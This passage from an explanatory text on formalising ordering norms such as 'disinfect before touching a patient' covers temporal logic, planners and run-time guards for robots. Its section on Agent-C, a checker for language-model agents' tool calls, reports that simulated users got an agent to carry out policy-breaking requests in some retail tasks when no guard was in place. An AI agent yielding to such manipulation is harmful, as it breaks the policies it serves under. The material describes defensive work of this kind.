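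The formula $\mathbf{F}(d \wedge \mathbf{F}t)$ gives the right answer on the first two rows, the two runs a designer is most likely to try. It wrongly accepts "*t*, *d*, *t*" because it requires only some disinfection with a touch at the same step or later, and doesn't restrict what happens before that disinfection. A robot planning with it could therefore touch a patient with a dirty gripper, disinfect, and touch the patient again. The formula also wrongly rejects every run with no touching, because it requires the robot to touch somebody.

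Because *t* marks only the start of contact, the row "*d*, *t*, *t*" describes two separate touches, not one long one.

### Ready-made versions

Designers can start from existing patterns instead of writing these formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 formal specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields such as avionics, communication protocols and databases, and found that 511 matched one of a small set of patterns. The most common pattern, "response", requires one thing to follow another and accounted for 245 specifications. "Precedence", which requires one thing to come before another, accounted for 26.

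For the ward rule, their precedence pattern gives

$$\mathbf{F}t \rightarrow \big(\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,(d \wedge \neg t)\big)$$

This is equivalent to $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$, so it rejects the "both at once" trace. But *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, on the project's Specification Patterns website, gives the weak-until formula, which accepts that trace. Two programmers using "the precedence pattern" can therefore get different verdicts. Dwyer and colleagues also warn that the pattern doesn't pair each later event with its own earlier one, so neither version requires a new disinfection for each touch.

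The patterns have scopes, which restrict a rule to part of a run. Suppose the hospital wants one disinfection per visit. With *e* for entering the patient's zone and *l* for leaving it, the scope "after *e* until *l*" gives

$$\mathbf{G}\big((e \wedge \neg l) \rightarrow (\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,(d \vee l))\big)$$

The similar scope "between *e* and *l*" applies only if the robot eventually leaves, so it allows a touch with a dirty gripper if the run ends at the bedside.

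PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, also has a ready-made version. Its third version added constraints on the whole course of a plan. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) define `(sometime-before φ ψ)` to mean that whenever $\varphi$ is true, $\psi$ was true at a strictly earlier state. The later condition is written first, so the ward rule is `(sometime-before t d)`, where *t* and *d* stand for conditions on the state. It's easy to reverse the two by mistake, which would require a touch before every disinfection, so the planner would allow "*t*, then *d*" and reject "*d*, then *t*".

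A few more features of PDDL3 can mislead somebody used to LTL. A condition without a temporal operator applies to the first step in LTL, but to the final state in PDDL3. PDDL3 constraints also can't mention actions directly, only states, so the designer needs a state condition that records each action. And because PDDL3 restricts how operators can nest, the designer can't translate the "new *d*" formula directly, and instead needs a condition such as "clean" that becomes false after contact, together with an "always" constraint.

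### How people misread the formulas

Even people who know LTL make mistakes with formulas of this size. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students on a logic course and researchers with some experience of LTL. The questions were about a panel of three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. In the three later rounds of the study, 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students translated in both directions:

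| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and a designer has to write the norm. The participants had no solver to check their answers, so error rates might be lower in practice. But a solver can only compare the formula with a system, and Greenman and colleagues point out that it will miss an error that both share.

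About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, read strong until as if it were weak. In the ward example, this mistake leads people to write $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$, which requires the robot to disinfect its gripper even if $t$ never happens.

Others believed that the left side of an "until" must become false when the right side becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare the two readings in *Eventually, Understanding*, slides about a tutoring program based on the studies. Someone with the second reading would think $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ requires the robot to touch the patient as soon as disinfection ends, and might "correct" the formula even though it has no such requirement.

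The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For the ward rule this gives $t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}d$, which constrains only the first step. The mistake is especially easy to miss because this formula gives the same answers as $\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}d)$ on all seven traces in the table. The trace "idle, *t*" exposes it because it satisfies the faulty formula but not the correct one.

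The mistake in $\mathbf{F}(d \wedge \mathbf{F}t)$ is also common. People seem to think that "eventually" refers to the first suitable step, when any suitable step will do. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once. Fourteen people gave a formula meaning that red is eventually on and stays off afterwards, which allows red to go on and off any number of times beforehand.

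Some of the fourteen had attended a research symposium on finite-trace logics or were colleagues of attendees. This subgroup got 34% of its formulas wrong, though some of its members had a 15-minute limit.

The published patterns contain a similar slip. Suppose the ward rule applies only after the hospital has declared an outbreak, *q*. For precedence "after *q*", Specification Patterns gives

$$\mathbf{G}\neg q \;\vee\; \mathbf{F}\big(q \wedge (\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\big)$$

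In the trace "*q*, *t*, *q*", the robot touches a patient with a dirty gripper during the outbreak, and the hospital then repeats its declaration. The second declaration satisfies "eventually" because no touch follows it, so the formula accepts the run. A ready-made formula therefore needs as much testing as a home-made one. The formula $\neg q\,\mathbf{W}\,(q \wedge (\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d))$ fixes the error by tying the rule to the first declaration. The website uses an "until" of this kind for its longer precedence chains.

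The study of finite traces also found that people had trouble with "next". In one question, they had to describe a formula requiring that whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. With the strong "next", red must always come on again two steps later, so no finite trace in which red is ever on can satisfy the formula. Seven answers did not reflect this, including one from the symposium group.

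### Minutes between disinfection and touch

LTL describes the order of steps but doesn't measure the time between them. "*d*, then *t*" satisfies the ward rule whether the touch comes after one second or six hours. Suppose the hospital wants the disinfectant to dry for 30 seconds and considers a gripper clean for ten minutes. If every step lasts the same amount of time, the designer can count steps with nested "next" operators. But at ten steps per second, ten minutes is 6,000 steps, and the formula becomes wrong if somebody changes the logging rate.

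Timed logics attach an interval to each operator. With steps of one second, a past-tense version of the norm is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[30,\,600]}\,d\big)$$

This says that at every touch, some disinfection ended between 30 and 600 seconds earlier.

In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use metric interval temporal logic, which adds a time interval to "until". The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to come true after a delay within *I*, and $\varphi$ to stay true until then. They trained simulated robots to meet such time limits on two grids and in an office.

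The paper's version of the logic has no past operators, so the designer has to rewrite the ten-minute limit as a ban on touching after ten minutes without disinfection.

$$(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\neg d \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[600,600]}\neg t\big)$$

The first part covers touches in the first ten minutes of the run. The more natural-looking formula $\mathbf{G}(d \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\,t)$, "after disinfecting, touch within ten minutes", expresses a different norm. It requires the robot to touch somebody after each disinfection, yet allows it to touch a second patient hours later without disinfecting again. The `always-within` constraint in PDDL3 has the same forward-looking form, and PDDL3 has no operator that limits how long ago something happened.

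Timed partial orders are an alternative to formulas. The designer draws a graph of events with arrows for "before" and adds clocks. Some events reset a clock, and others may happen only when a clock reading is within a limit. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (Escobar and Lahijanian, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that collects a triage report and then oversees a blood draw and a scan, in either order. After both, it delivers the results to a physician and the patient's file to a social worker, also in either order. A clock starts when the robot collects the report. The blood draw must happen within 15 minutes and the delivery to the physician within 60.

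Escobar and Lahijanian extend this scheme to allow time limits between events that have no fixed order, such as a blood draw and a scan within 20 minutes of each other. They also allow events to depend on conditions. For example, if the robot passes near the cardiac wing, it must also pick up an ECG report and deliver it to a cardiologist within 15 minutes.

For the ward rule, the graph has an arrow from disinfecting to touching. Disinfecting resets a clock, and touching requires that clock to read between 30 seconds and ten minutes. A nurse could probably check this graph more easily than the timed formulas. But every active event must happen exactly once, so the graph describes a particular task and can't serve as a standing rule. It rejects "*d* alone" and "neither", and forty touches need forty separate touching events. Conditions can switch events off, but a condition counts as met if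 it is true anywhere in the run, so the definition doesn't require the robot to pick up the ECG report after it has passed the cardiac wing.

### Five questions, a formula and a test

Before choosing a formula, the designer should put these questions to the people who follow the norm:

1. **Must X happen even if Y never does?** If not, use weak until or release. If so, add $\mathbf{F}d$.
2. **Is it acceptable for X and Y to fall in the same step?** If so, use $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$. If not, use $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$.
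3. **How long does one X last?** If it covers the rest of the run, the formula from question 2 is enough. If each Y needs its own X, restart the formula after every Y. If X lasts for a visit, use the "after … until" scope. If other events can cancel X, such as contact with a neighbour's bed rail, define "clean" as a condition and write $\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathit{clean})$.
4. **Can the run end straight after Y?** If so, any "next" that follows Y must be the weak one.
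5. **Is there a shortest or longest time between X and Y?** If so, use a timed logic, or a timed partial order if the task is a fixed list of events.

Suppose the hospital answers that the robot need not disinfect if it touches nobody, that the two events may not share a step, that each touch needs its own disinfection, that a run can end with a touch, and that there is no time limit. The formula is then

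$$(d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big(t \rightarrow \bigcirc_w(d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t)\big)$$

You can test the formula on the seven traces from the table and two more: "idle, *t*", which catches a missing "always", and "*d*, *t*, *d*, *t*", which catches a formula that allows only one touch. The infection-control staff should judge each trace before you run the formula, so that its results don't influence them. For this hospital, the formula should accept "*d*, *t*", "*d* alone", "neither" and "*d*, *t*, *d*, *t*", and reject the other five. If the staff's verdict on a trace differs from the formula's result, you need to find out whether the formula is wrong or the staff answered one of the five questions differently from how they actually work.

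## Computing and carrying out a plan that keeps the order

Once the designer has chosen a formula, a planner has to find actions that satisfy it, and the robot's software has to carry them out in the required order. Both the planner and the software rely on the automaton to do this.

### The automaton for the ward rule

The automaton for $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ has the same three states as before: *waiting* (the robot has not yet disinfected), *released* (it has), and *violated*. A run satisfies the formula if it ends in *waiting* or *released*.

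The other versions of the rule need the same three states and differ in only a few entries:

| Formula | *d* and *t* together while waiting | Touch while released | May the run end in *waiting*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ | released | released | yes |
| $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ | released | released | no |
| $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$ | violated | released | yes |
| $d\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg t$, restarted after every touch | violated | waiting | yes |

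### Searching a small ward by hand

Suppose the ward has a corridor with a dispenser at one end and a bed at the other. The robot starts in the corridor, and its task is to touch the patient. It can move between neighbouring places, disinfect at the dispenser and touch at the bed. The planner searches the product, whose states are pairs of a place and an automaton state. It looks at everything the robot can reach with one action, then with two, and so on:

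| Actions | Pairs reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | corridor, waiting |
| 1 | dispenser, waiting; bed, waiting |
| 2 | dispenser, released; bed, violated (discarded) |
| 3 | corridor, released |
| 4 | bed, released |
| 5 | the robot touches the patient, and the automaton stays in *released* |

The plan is to go to the dispenser, disinfect, return to the corridor, go to the bed and touch the patient. Without the norm, the robot would need only two actions.

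This plan passes through the corridor twice. A search over places alone could not find the plan because it would discard the second visit as already explored. The product represents the two visits as different states.

Two failures are easy to produce on this map. If the door to the dispenser is locked, the search runs out of pairs without reaching *released*, and the planner reports that no plan exists. If the designer gives the planner the norm but forgets the task, the starting pair already satisfies the formula, so the planner returns an empty plan and the robot never touches anybody.

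### When actions can fail

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes the version for MDPs, which builds on earlier work in robot control. The formula $(\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d) \wedge \mathbf{F}t$, for example, adds the task to the norm. Its automaton has a fourth state, *done*, for runs in which the robot has disinfected and then touched.

The first step is to build the product. When the robot takes action *a* in the pair (*s*, *q*), the world moves to *s'* with its usual probability, and the automaton moves according to the atoms $L(s')$ that are true in *s'*:

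$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *T* gives the probabilities in the original model and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule.

The second step is to find the sets of pairs in which the robot can keep the formula forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz use infinite runs, which have no last state to check, so their automaton accepts a run based on which states the run visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. The planner therefore looks for end components. An end component is a set of pairs, with some of the available actions, that the robot never has to leave and within which it can get from any pair to any other. On the ward, the end components that keep the formula consist of *done* pairs, where the robot can idle forever.

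The last step is to maximise the chance of reaching a good set. Let $p(x)$ be the highest possible chance from pair *x*. It is 1 inside the good sets and 0 wherever the robot can no longer reach one. Everywhere else,

$$p(x) = \max_a \sum_{x'} T^{\times}(x,a,x')\,p(x')$$

A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, solves these equations for all pairs at once.

For example, suppose the nearest dispenser works with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams for the day. A second dispenser, equally unreliable, is beyond the beds, and each time the robot passes the beds there is a 5% chance that its arm brushes against a patient. Once the robot has disinfected, it can always complete the task. Trying the near dispenser first succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.9855$. Trying the far one first succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.9855 \approx 0.936$, because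 the robot must first pass the beds with a dirty gripper. The planner therefore tries the near dispenser first.

Under the resulting policy, the robot passes the bed when the automaton is in *waiting* and touches the patient when the automaton is in *released*. The robot is in the same place both times, so its software has to keep updating the automaton state as it runs. If the software restarts and loses that state, the robot will at best disinfect again. At worst, the software could default to *released*, and the robot could touch the patient with a dirty gripper.

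This method has three typical failures:

- **The designer leaves out $\mathbf{F}t$.** The *waiting* pairs then form a good set themselves, so the robot has a 100% chance of success if it does nothing. It never touches anybody.
- **Several actions are equally good.** Walking back and forth between the corridor and the dispenser doesn't lower the chance of eventual success. Kasenberg and Scheutz have the policy give every such action some probability, which guarantees progress in the end, but the robot may wander first.
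- **The robot can't keep all its norms.** The highest chance is then 0, so all policies tie, and the planner may return one that breaks norms the robot could have kept. Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the robot suspend norms at a cost, which belongs to the weighing of norms.

### What it costs to remember the order

Call an automaton state live if the run can still satisfy the formula from it. One ordering norm has two live states, *waiting* and *released*. How many a set of norms needs depends on how they are connected:

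| Ten "X before Y" constraints | Live states |
|---|---|
| Ten separate pairs of actions | $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ |
| Ten different Xs before a single Y | $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ |
| One chain of eleven actions | 11 |
| A single X before ten different Ys | 2 |

With separate pairs, any subset of the Xs may have happened, and the automaton has to record which. In a chain, the fifth action can happen only after the first four, so the automaton only has to track how far the robot has got. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists a short chain among the common patterns for robots, $(\neg\varphi_3\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2) \wedge (\neg\varphi_2\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_1)$. This chain has two constraints, and its automaton has three live states.

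The product multiplies these numbers by the number of world states. If the ward model has 1,000 world states, the product has about a million live pairs in the first case and 11,000 in the chain.

The rule about patient zones shows how much connections between norms can reduce the number of states. With 3 grippers and 20 patients, the rule takes sixty formulas, and sixty unconnected norms would have $2^{60}$ live states, more than a billion billion. But at any time each gripper is clean for everyone, clean for one patient only, or clean for nobody, which makes 22 possibilities per gripper and $22^3 = 10{,}648$ for all three. A planner that creates states only as the search reaches them can handle this, but one that first lists all $2^{60}$ combinations will run out of memory before it starts to search.

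### Keys and doors

For robots that need a key to pass each door, You and colleagues divide the free space into convex regions, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the region. These regions and their connections form a graph, which the planner copies once for each set of keys the robot could be holding. When the robot collects a key, it moves to the copy in which that key's door is open. The copies serve as automaton states, and a shortest path through them gives the order of the keys and the curve the robot follows.

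On a map with five keys, the planner needed only nine of the 32 possible copies. The larger gain was in setup, where it built the copies in 0.04 seconds, more than 50,000 times faster than a general method that accepts any LTL formula. It solved the problem in 1.6 seconds, about 3.5 times faster than the general method.

You and colleagues also tested 29 mazes with up to ten keys, and found paths that were at most 2% longer than the shortest possible. Three of the mazes have the same size and ten keys each, but differ in how freely the robot can choose the order. The first column gives the largest number of different key sets of equal size that the robot could hold:

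| Most key sets of one size | Copies of the map | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 3.7 s |
| 6 | 39 | 30 s |
| 20 | 79 | 106 s |

So the number of norms is a poor guide to planning time. Another experiment had no doors, and the robot had to visit eleven regions in any order, starting and ending at one of them. This took 1,024 copies and 192 seconds on average, although the basic map had only eleven nodes. An ordering norm can make planning faster by ruling out most orders.

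However, geometry can affect planning time more than the ordering constraints do. A dungeon from the video game *The Legend of Zelda* has only six keys and at most three key sets of any one size, but its rooms are full of small obstacles. The fast method took 74 seconds to return a path 9.5% longer than the shortest one, which took about six hours to find.

In the original game, opening a door also uses up a key, which none of the paper's eight rule types can express. The same problem arises in a hospital that wants a new disinfection for each touch. If the designer models disinfection as an ordinary key, the robot will disinfect once and then touch every patient. The rules lack a way to return to an earlier copy of the map, which the automaton provides through its step from *released* to *waiting*.

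*Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications in Dynamic Environments* (You, Lindemann and Summers, 2026) extends the method to keys, doors and obstacles that move. It treats time as an extra dimension, in which a moving region becomes a fixed shape, and the number of copies stays the same. A ward robot could then plan to meet a dispenser on a moving trolley. Regions may move, grow and shrink but not rotate. A key can also be available only between two given clock times, but this can't express "touch within ten minutes of disinfecting", which depends on when the robot disinfects.

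### Writing the automaton into the planner's actions

Many robots use task and motion planners, which choose both the actions ("place the white block") and the geometry, such as grasps and arm paths. Some of these planners generate the geometry during the search, using samplers called streams, so the list of objects keeps growing. Earlier ways of adding LTL to a planner don't work with these planners because they need the full list in advance, add bookkeeping actions between the real ones, or use constructs that the stream planner doesn't support.

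Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, solve this by writing the automaton into the general definition of each action, which exists before any objects do. On the ward, the action "touch" would get an extra effect that deletes a token named *Valid* if the automaton is in *waiting*. The token must still be present at the end of the plan, and no action can restore it, so the forbidden touch remains possible in the model but makes the goal unreachable. Standard planners' estimate of the remaining distance to the goal then becomes infinite, and they drop the branch before working on its geometry.

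The experiments used three simulated settings with growing sets of constraints. On a tabletop with four coloured blocks, the full set had nine constraints. Four were orderings such as "place white before moving red", written $\neg\mathit{Moved}(r)\,\mathbf{U}\,\mathit{Placed}(w)$, four kept the blocks out of a danger area, and one required the robot to place them all. A sorting task had sixteen constraints, nine of which ordered each of three blocks before each of three others. Together, those nine have eight live states rather than 512, because they depend on only three events.

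Each added constraint increased compilation time by 30 to 80 milliseconds. The planner spent most of the total time on grounding, which turns general actions into specific ones for particular objects. It repeats this step whenever a candidate plan fails geometrically. In a harder test, every added constraint ruled out the plan the robot would have chosen without constraints, for instance by reversing the order of two of its events. Compilation time still grew in proportion to the number of constraints.

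A more obvious design adds a precondition that makes the forbidden touch impossible. Zaman and Neary tried this with the same formulas. Both designs accept exactly the same plans, but the planner's translator splits each complicated precondition into many separate actions. The number of actions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so the planner can time out on a problem that has a solution. On the tabletop and in a kitchen, it ran out of time with only a few constraints. In the sorting task, it ran out of memory with fifteen.

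Zaman and Neary also compared seven compilers on 30 ordinary planning problems with published PDDL3 constraints. Four solved all 30, including one problem with 128 constraints. These four included their own compiler and Plan4Past, which takes formulas in the past tense. On the 11 problems that all seven solved, their compiler and the planner took 1.88 seconds on average, compared with 2.47 for Plan4Past. The fastest compiler took 1.15 seconds but solved only 22 of the 30. For ordering norms in ordinary planning, the choice of compiler therefore matters mainly when there are many constraints.

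The constraints in this system cover the facts that actions change, not the motion in between. If the arm brushes against a patient on its way to the dispenser, *t* never becomes true in the plan, so the plan passes every check even though the robot breaks the norm. To prevent this, the designer can add an atom for routes that pass too close to a bed, like the one for the danger area on the tabletop.

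"No plan found" can have several causes. These checks separate them:

1. Remove the norm and plan again. If there is still no plan, the fault lies in the map or the task.
2. Look at the automaton's state after it has read the atoms that are true at the start. If it is already in *violated*, no action can help.
3. Start the automaton in *released*. If a plan appears, the robot can't reach or complete X.
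4. Check whether the planner finished its search or hit a time or memory limit. If it hit a limit, a plan may still exist, so try again with half of the constraints.

### Guards that block actions

A guard is a backup for a robot that may depart from its plan or has no plan for the whole run. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) defines a guard as a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states it allows. A good guard prevents every violation, allows everything that complies with the norm, and always leaves at least one next state.

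Alechina and colleagues say that a guard *enforces* a norm if every run it allows complies, and *perfectly enforces* it if it also allows every compliant run. No guard can perfectly enforce every norm, but one that looks far enough ahead can perfectly enforce safety norms, which a run can only break at some definite step. The weak rule $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ is a safety norm, and to enforce it perfectly the guard only has to block touching while the automaton is in *waiting*.

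By contrast, no finite history breaks the norm "eventually disinfect", because the robot could still disinfect later, however long it has waited. If the guard always allows another step of waiting, the robot can wait forever. If the guard sets a deadline at noon, it enforces the norm but also forbids disinfecting at one o'clock, which the norm allows. The strong version $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ includes this requirement, so a guard can enforce it only by also forbidding some behaviour that it allows.

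The guard also has to act early enough. Suppose a lifting routine swings the arm, lowers it and makes contact, and the software can't interrupt the routine. A guard that checks only the next step will try to block the touch at the moment of contact, when the robot has no alternative left. The log will then list the touch as blocked even though it happened. Alechina and colleagues show that for norms about individual states, looking one step ahead is enough if the guard has an explicit list of prohibited next states. Here the list should include "arm swinging towards the patient with a gripper that isn't clean". For some other LTL norms, the guard has to look as far ahead as the longest path through the model that never repeats a state.

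A guard only prohibits, so even a perfect one can leave the robot stuck at the bedside. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, therefore designed a mechanism that both blocks forbidden actions and triggers required ones. Their example is a rescue robot that has to tell the other searchers that a room is surveyed before it goes to another room. The software translates this norm into rules for single steps, with an extra atom *w* for "waiting":

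- If the robot is in a surveyed room, it may not leave now, and either *w* is true or it has sent the message.
- If *w* is true, then at the next step the robot may not leave, and either *w* is still true or it has sent the message.

The atom *w* represents the automaton's *waiting* state. The rules allow *w* to stay true forever, so they don't force the robot to send the message. If the software always chooses *w*, the robot stays in the first room and never searches the second. The designer can prevent this by having the software choose the message whenever the robot can send it.

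### When the norm arrives after the action

The rescue robot adopts its norm at run time because each team it joins may have different rules. Suppose the robot on the ward touches a patient at 9:00 and the hospital adopts the disinfection rule at 9:10. The software can then apply the rule in at least three ways. It can judge the whole run from the start of the shift. It can restart the automaton at the moment of adoption. Or it can judge only touches after adoption but search the full log for disinfections, using the past-tense formula $\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathbf{O}d)$ from that moment on.

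| Trace | Whole run | Restart at adoption | Later touches, full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*, adoption, *d*, *t* | no | yes | yes |
| *d*, adoption, *t* | yes | no | yes |
| *t*, *d*, adoption, *t* | no | no | yes |
| *t*, adoption, *t* | no | no | no |

Judging the whole run is the worst choice, because after one early touch the robot can no longer satisfy the formula. A planner will find no plan and a guard will have no compliant next state to offer, so in practice the robot freezes. Alechina and colleagues prove that no guard without dead ends can enforce a norm from such a history. Restarting is safe but can make the robot disinfect twice. The third option avoids both problems if the software was already logging disinfections before the records were needed.

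The choice of atoms can determine, without anyone noticing, whether an action taken before planning starts counts as a violation. In the system of Zaman and Neary, the automaton first reads the state in which planning starts. Suppose the robot has already moved the red block but not yet placed the white one, and then receives the rule "place white before moving red". If *Moved* stays true after the move, the automaton goes directly to *violated* and the problem has no solution. If *Moved* is true only at the moment of moving, the automaton starts in *waiting* and the earlier move doesn't count.

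The key-and-door planner of You and colleagues has a related ambiguity. One type of rule takes effect only once the robot has visited a trigger region. Under the formula, the robot must collect the key after the trigger, even if it already has it. But in the graph that the planner searches, a key collected earlier still opens the door. For the ward, the hospital should state explicitly whether a disinfection done before the rule took effect counts.

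### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Software agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call before it runs. Its main ordering rule is the predicate *Before*. In simplified form, *Before(P, P′)* means

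$$\forall i\;\big(\text{call } i \text{ is } P \;\rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\ \text{call } j \text{ is } P'\big)$$

This is the past-tense ward rule with *d* strictly earlier than *t*. The full predicate can also compare the details of the two calls. In one example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already searched for a user by email, the search succeeded, and that user owns the order. Identifying one customer therefore doesn't let the agent look up another customer's order.

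When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call doesn't run and the model has to produce another. The solver is a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold together. Agent-C can return to the start of the faulty call and regenerate it with open models, but it has to resend the whole prompt with closed ones. After a set number of failures, it records an error message, which the model receives at its next step.

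Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. With Agent-C, the agent kept to the policy on every task in every test.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
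| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29% of them without Agent-C and in none with it. All three models date from 2025, so the scores without Agent-C may be a poor guide to current models. The 100% score with Agent-C depends less on the model, because the solver checks every call, but it holds only for correctly written rules.

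The guard also improves utility, partly because a task counts towards utility only if the agent kept to the policy, so preventing a violation can turn a failure into a success. With Qwen3-32B, the check increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

*Before* takes the later action as its first argument, as in PDDL3, which is easy to get wrong. Kamath and colleagues give the example of someone who wants $P_0$, then $P_1$, then $P_2$, and writes *Before(P₀, P₁)* and *Before(P₁, P₂)*. These constraints require the reverse order, so the agent's correct first call is rejected. A chain with its arguments in the right order can still forbid too much. "Check the chart, disinfect, then touch" becomes *Before(touch, disinfect)* and *Before(disinfect, check)*, which stops the robot from disinfecting without checking the chart first, even when it isn't going to touch anyone.

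Like the simplest ward rule, *Before* is satisfied by one earlier call, however many later calls follow. Agent-C can read facts from the tools' records, so the designer could instead require that the gripper is recorded as clean at each touch. *Before* also covers the whole trace, so if the designer adds a *Before* rule after a call that breaks it, no continuation can comply. Agent-C would then reject every further call, including harmless ones, unless the designer limits the rule to calls made after its adoption.

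## Deciding when another norm overrides the order

A patient next to the ward robot loses her balance. She will hit the floor in two steps unless the robot takes hold of her immediately, but its gripper is dirty and disinfecting it takes three steps. The robot can't keep both the ward rule, $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$, and its other norm, that no patient may ever hit the floor, $\mathbf{G}\neg h$, where *h* stands for "a patient hits the floor".

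### Every plan scores zero

A planner that maximises the chance of keeping all norms at once can't choose between these three plans, because none of them has any chance of keeping both:

- Take hold of the patient immediately with the dirty gripper.
- Disinfect first, while the patient falls.
- Wait until she has fallen, then lift her with the dirty gripper.

The third plan breaks both norms, yet it ties with the first. The situation is a norm conflict, which Kasenberg defines as one where the probability of obeying every norm is zero.

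A near-conflict can be worse than a tie. If the patient has a 1% chance of regaining her balance on her own, disinfecting first has a 1% chance of satisfying both norms, while catching her still has none. The planner will therefore disinfect first, and she will fall 99 times out of 100.

Kasenberg and Scheutz explain that in logics with deontic operators, if two obligations can't both be met, very basic principles imply that everything is obligatory. Their method avoids this by looking for the least bad run instead of deriving obligations from one another.

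### Suspending a norm for one step

The method works as follows:

1. Each norm is a pair of a positive weight *w* and an LTL formula. There are no deontic operators, and every formula counts as obligatory.
2. At each step, the software chooses "keep" or "suspend" for each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as if the step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost of *w*.
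3. The violation cost of a run adds up these charges, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$\mathrm{Viol} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} \sum_i w_i\, s_i(k)$$

Here $s_i(k)$ is 1 if the software suspends norm *i* at step *k*, and 0 otherwise.

4. The planner builds the product of the world model and all the automata, treats the keep-or-suspend choices as part of each action, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost.

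For a single norm, Kasenberg equivalently measures the cost by the fewest steps that must be crossed out for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. In the run "*t*, *d*, *t*", crossing out the first step leaves "*d*, *t*", which satisfies the ward rule, so the cost is one charge of *w*.

The method first narrows the robot's actions to those with the lowest violation cost. Another algorithm can then use the remaining actions to pursue the robot's ordinary tasks. Even a norm with a tiny weight therefore takes precedence over any task that the designer hasn't written as a norm.

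The software also revises its past choices as the robot acts. If the arm unexpectedly brushes against a patient, the automaton would normally enter *violated* permanently. The software avoids this by retroactively marking the norm as suspended at that step, adding the cost, and continuing from *waiting*.

During planning, however, the robot must choose whether to suspend a norm before it knows the outcome, which can make it overestimate the cost of small risks. Suppose the ward rule is the only norm, its weight is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the arm has a 5% chance of brushing against a patient as the robot passes a bed. If the norm could be suspended in hindsight, only when contact had occurred, the expected cost of passing would be 0.25. But if the planner keeps the norm, it faces a 5% chance of reaching *violated*, which the algorithm assigns the maximum cost of $5/(1-0.99) = 500$, for an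 expected cost of about 25. The planner therefore suspends the norm in advance at a cost of 5, which is twenty times the expected cost in hindsight.

### Four tests with a vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms, with a person who moves between them. They chose four norms and weights, with $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
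| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In the first test, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't always follow it, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot suspends the norm now and then to recharge, because running out of power would suspend it forever.

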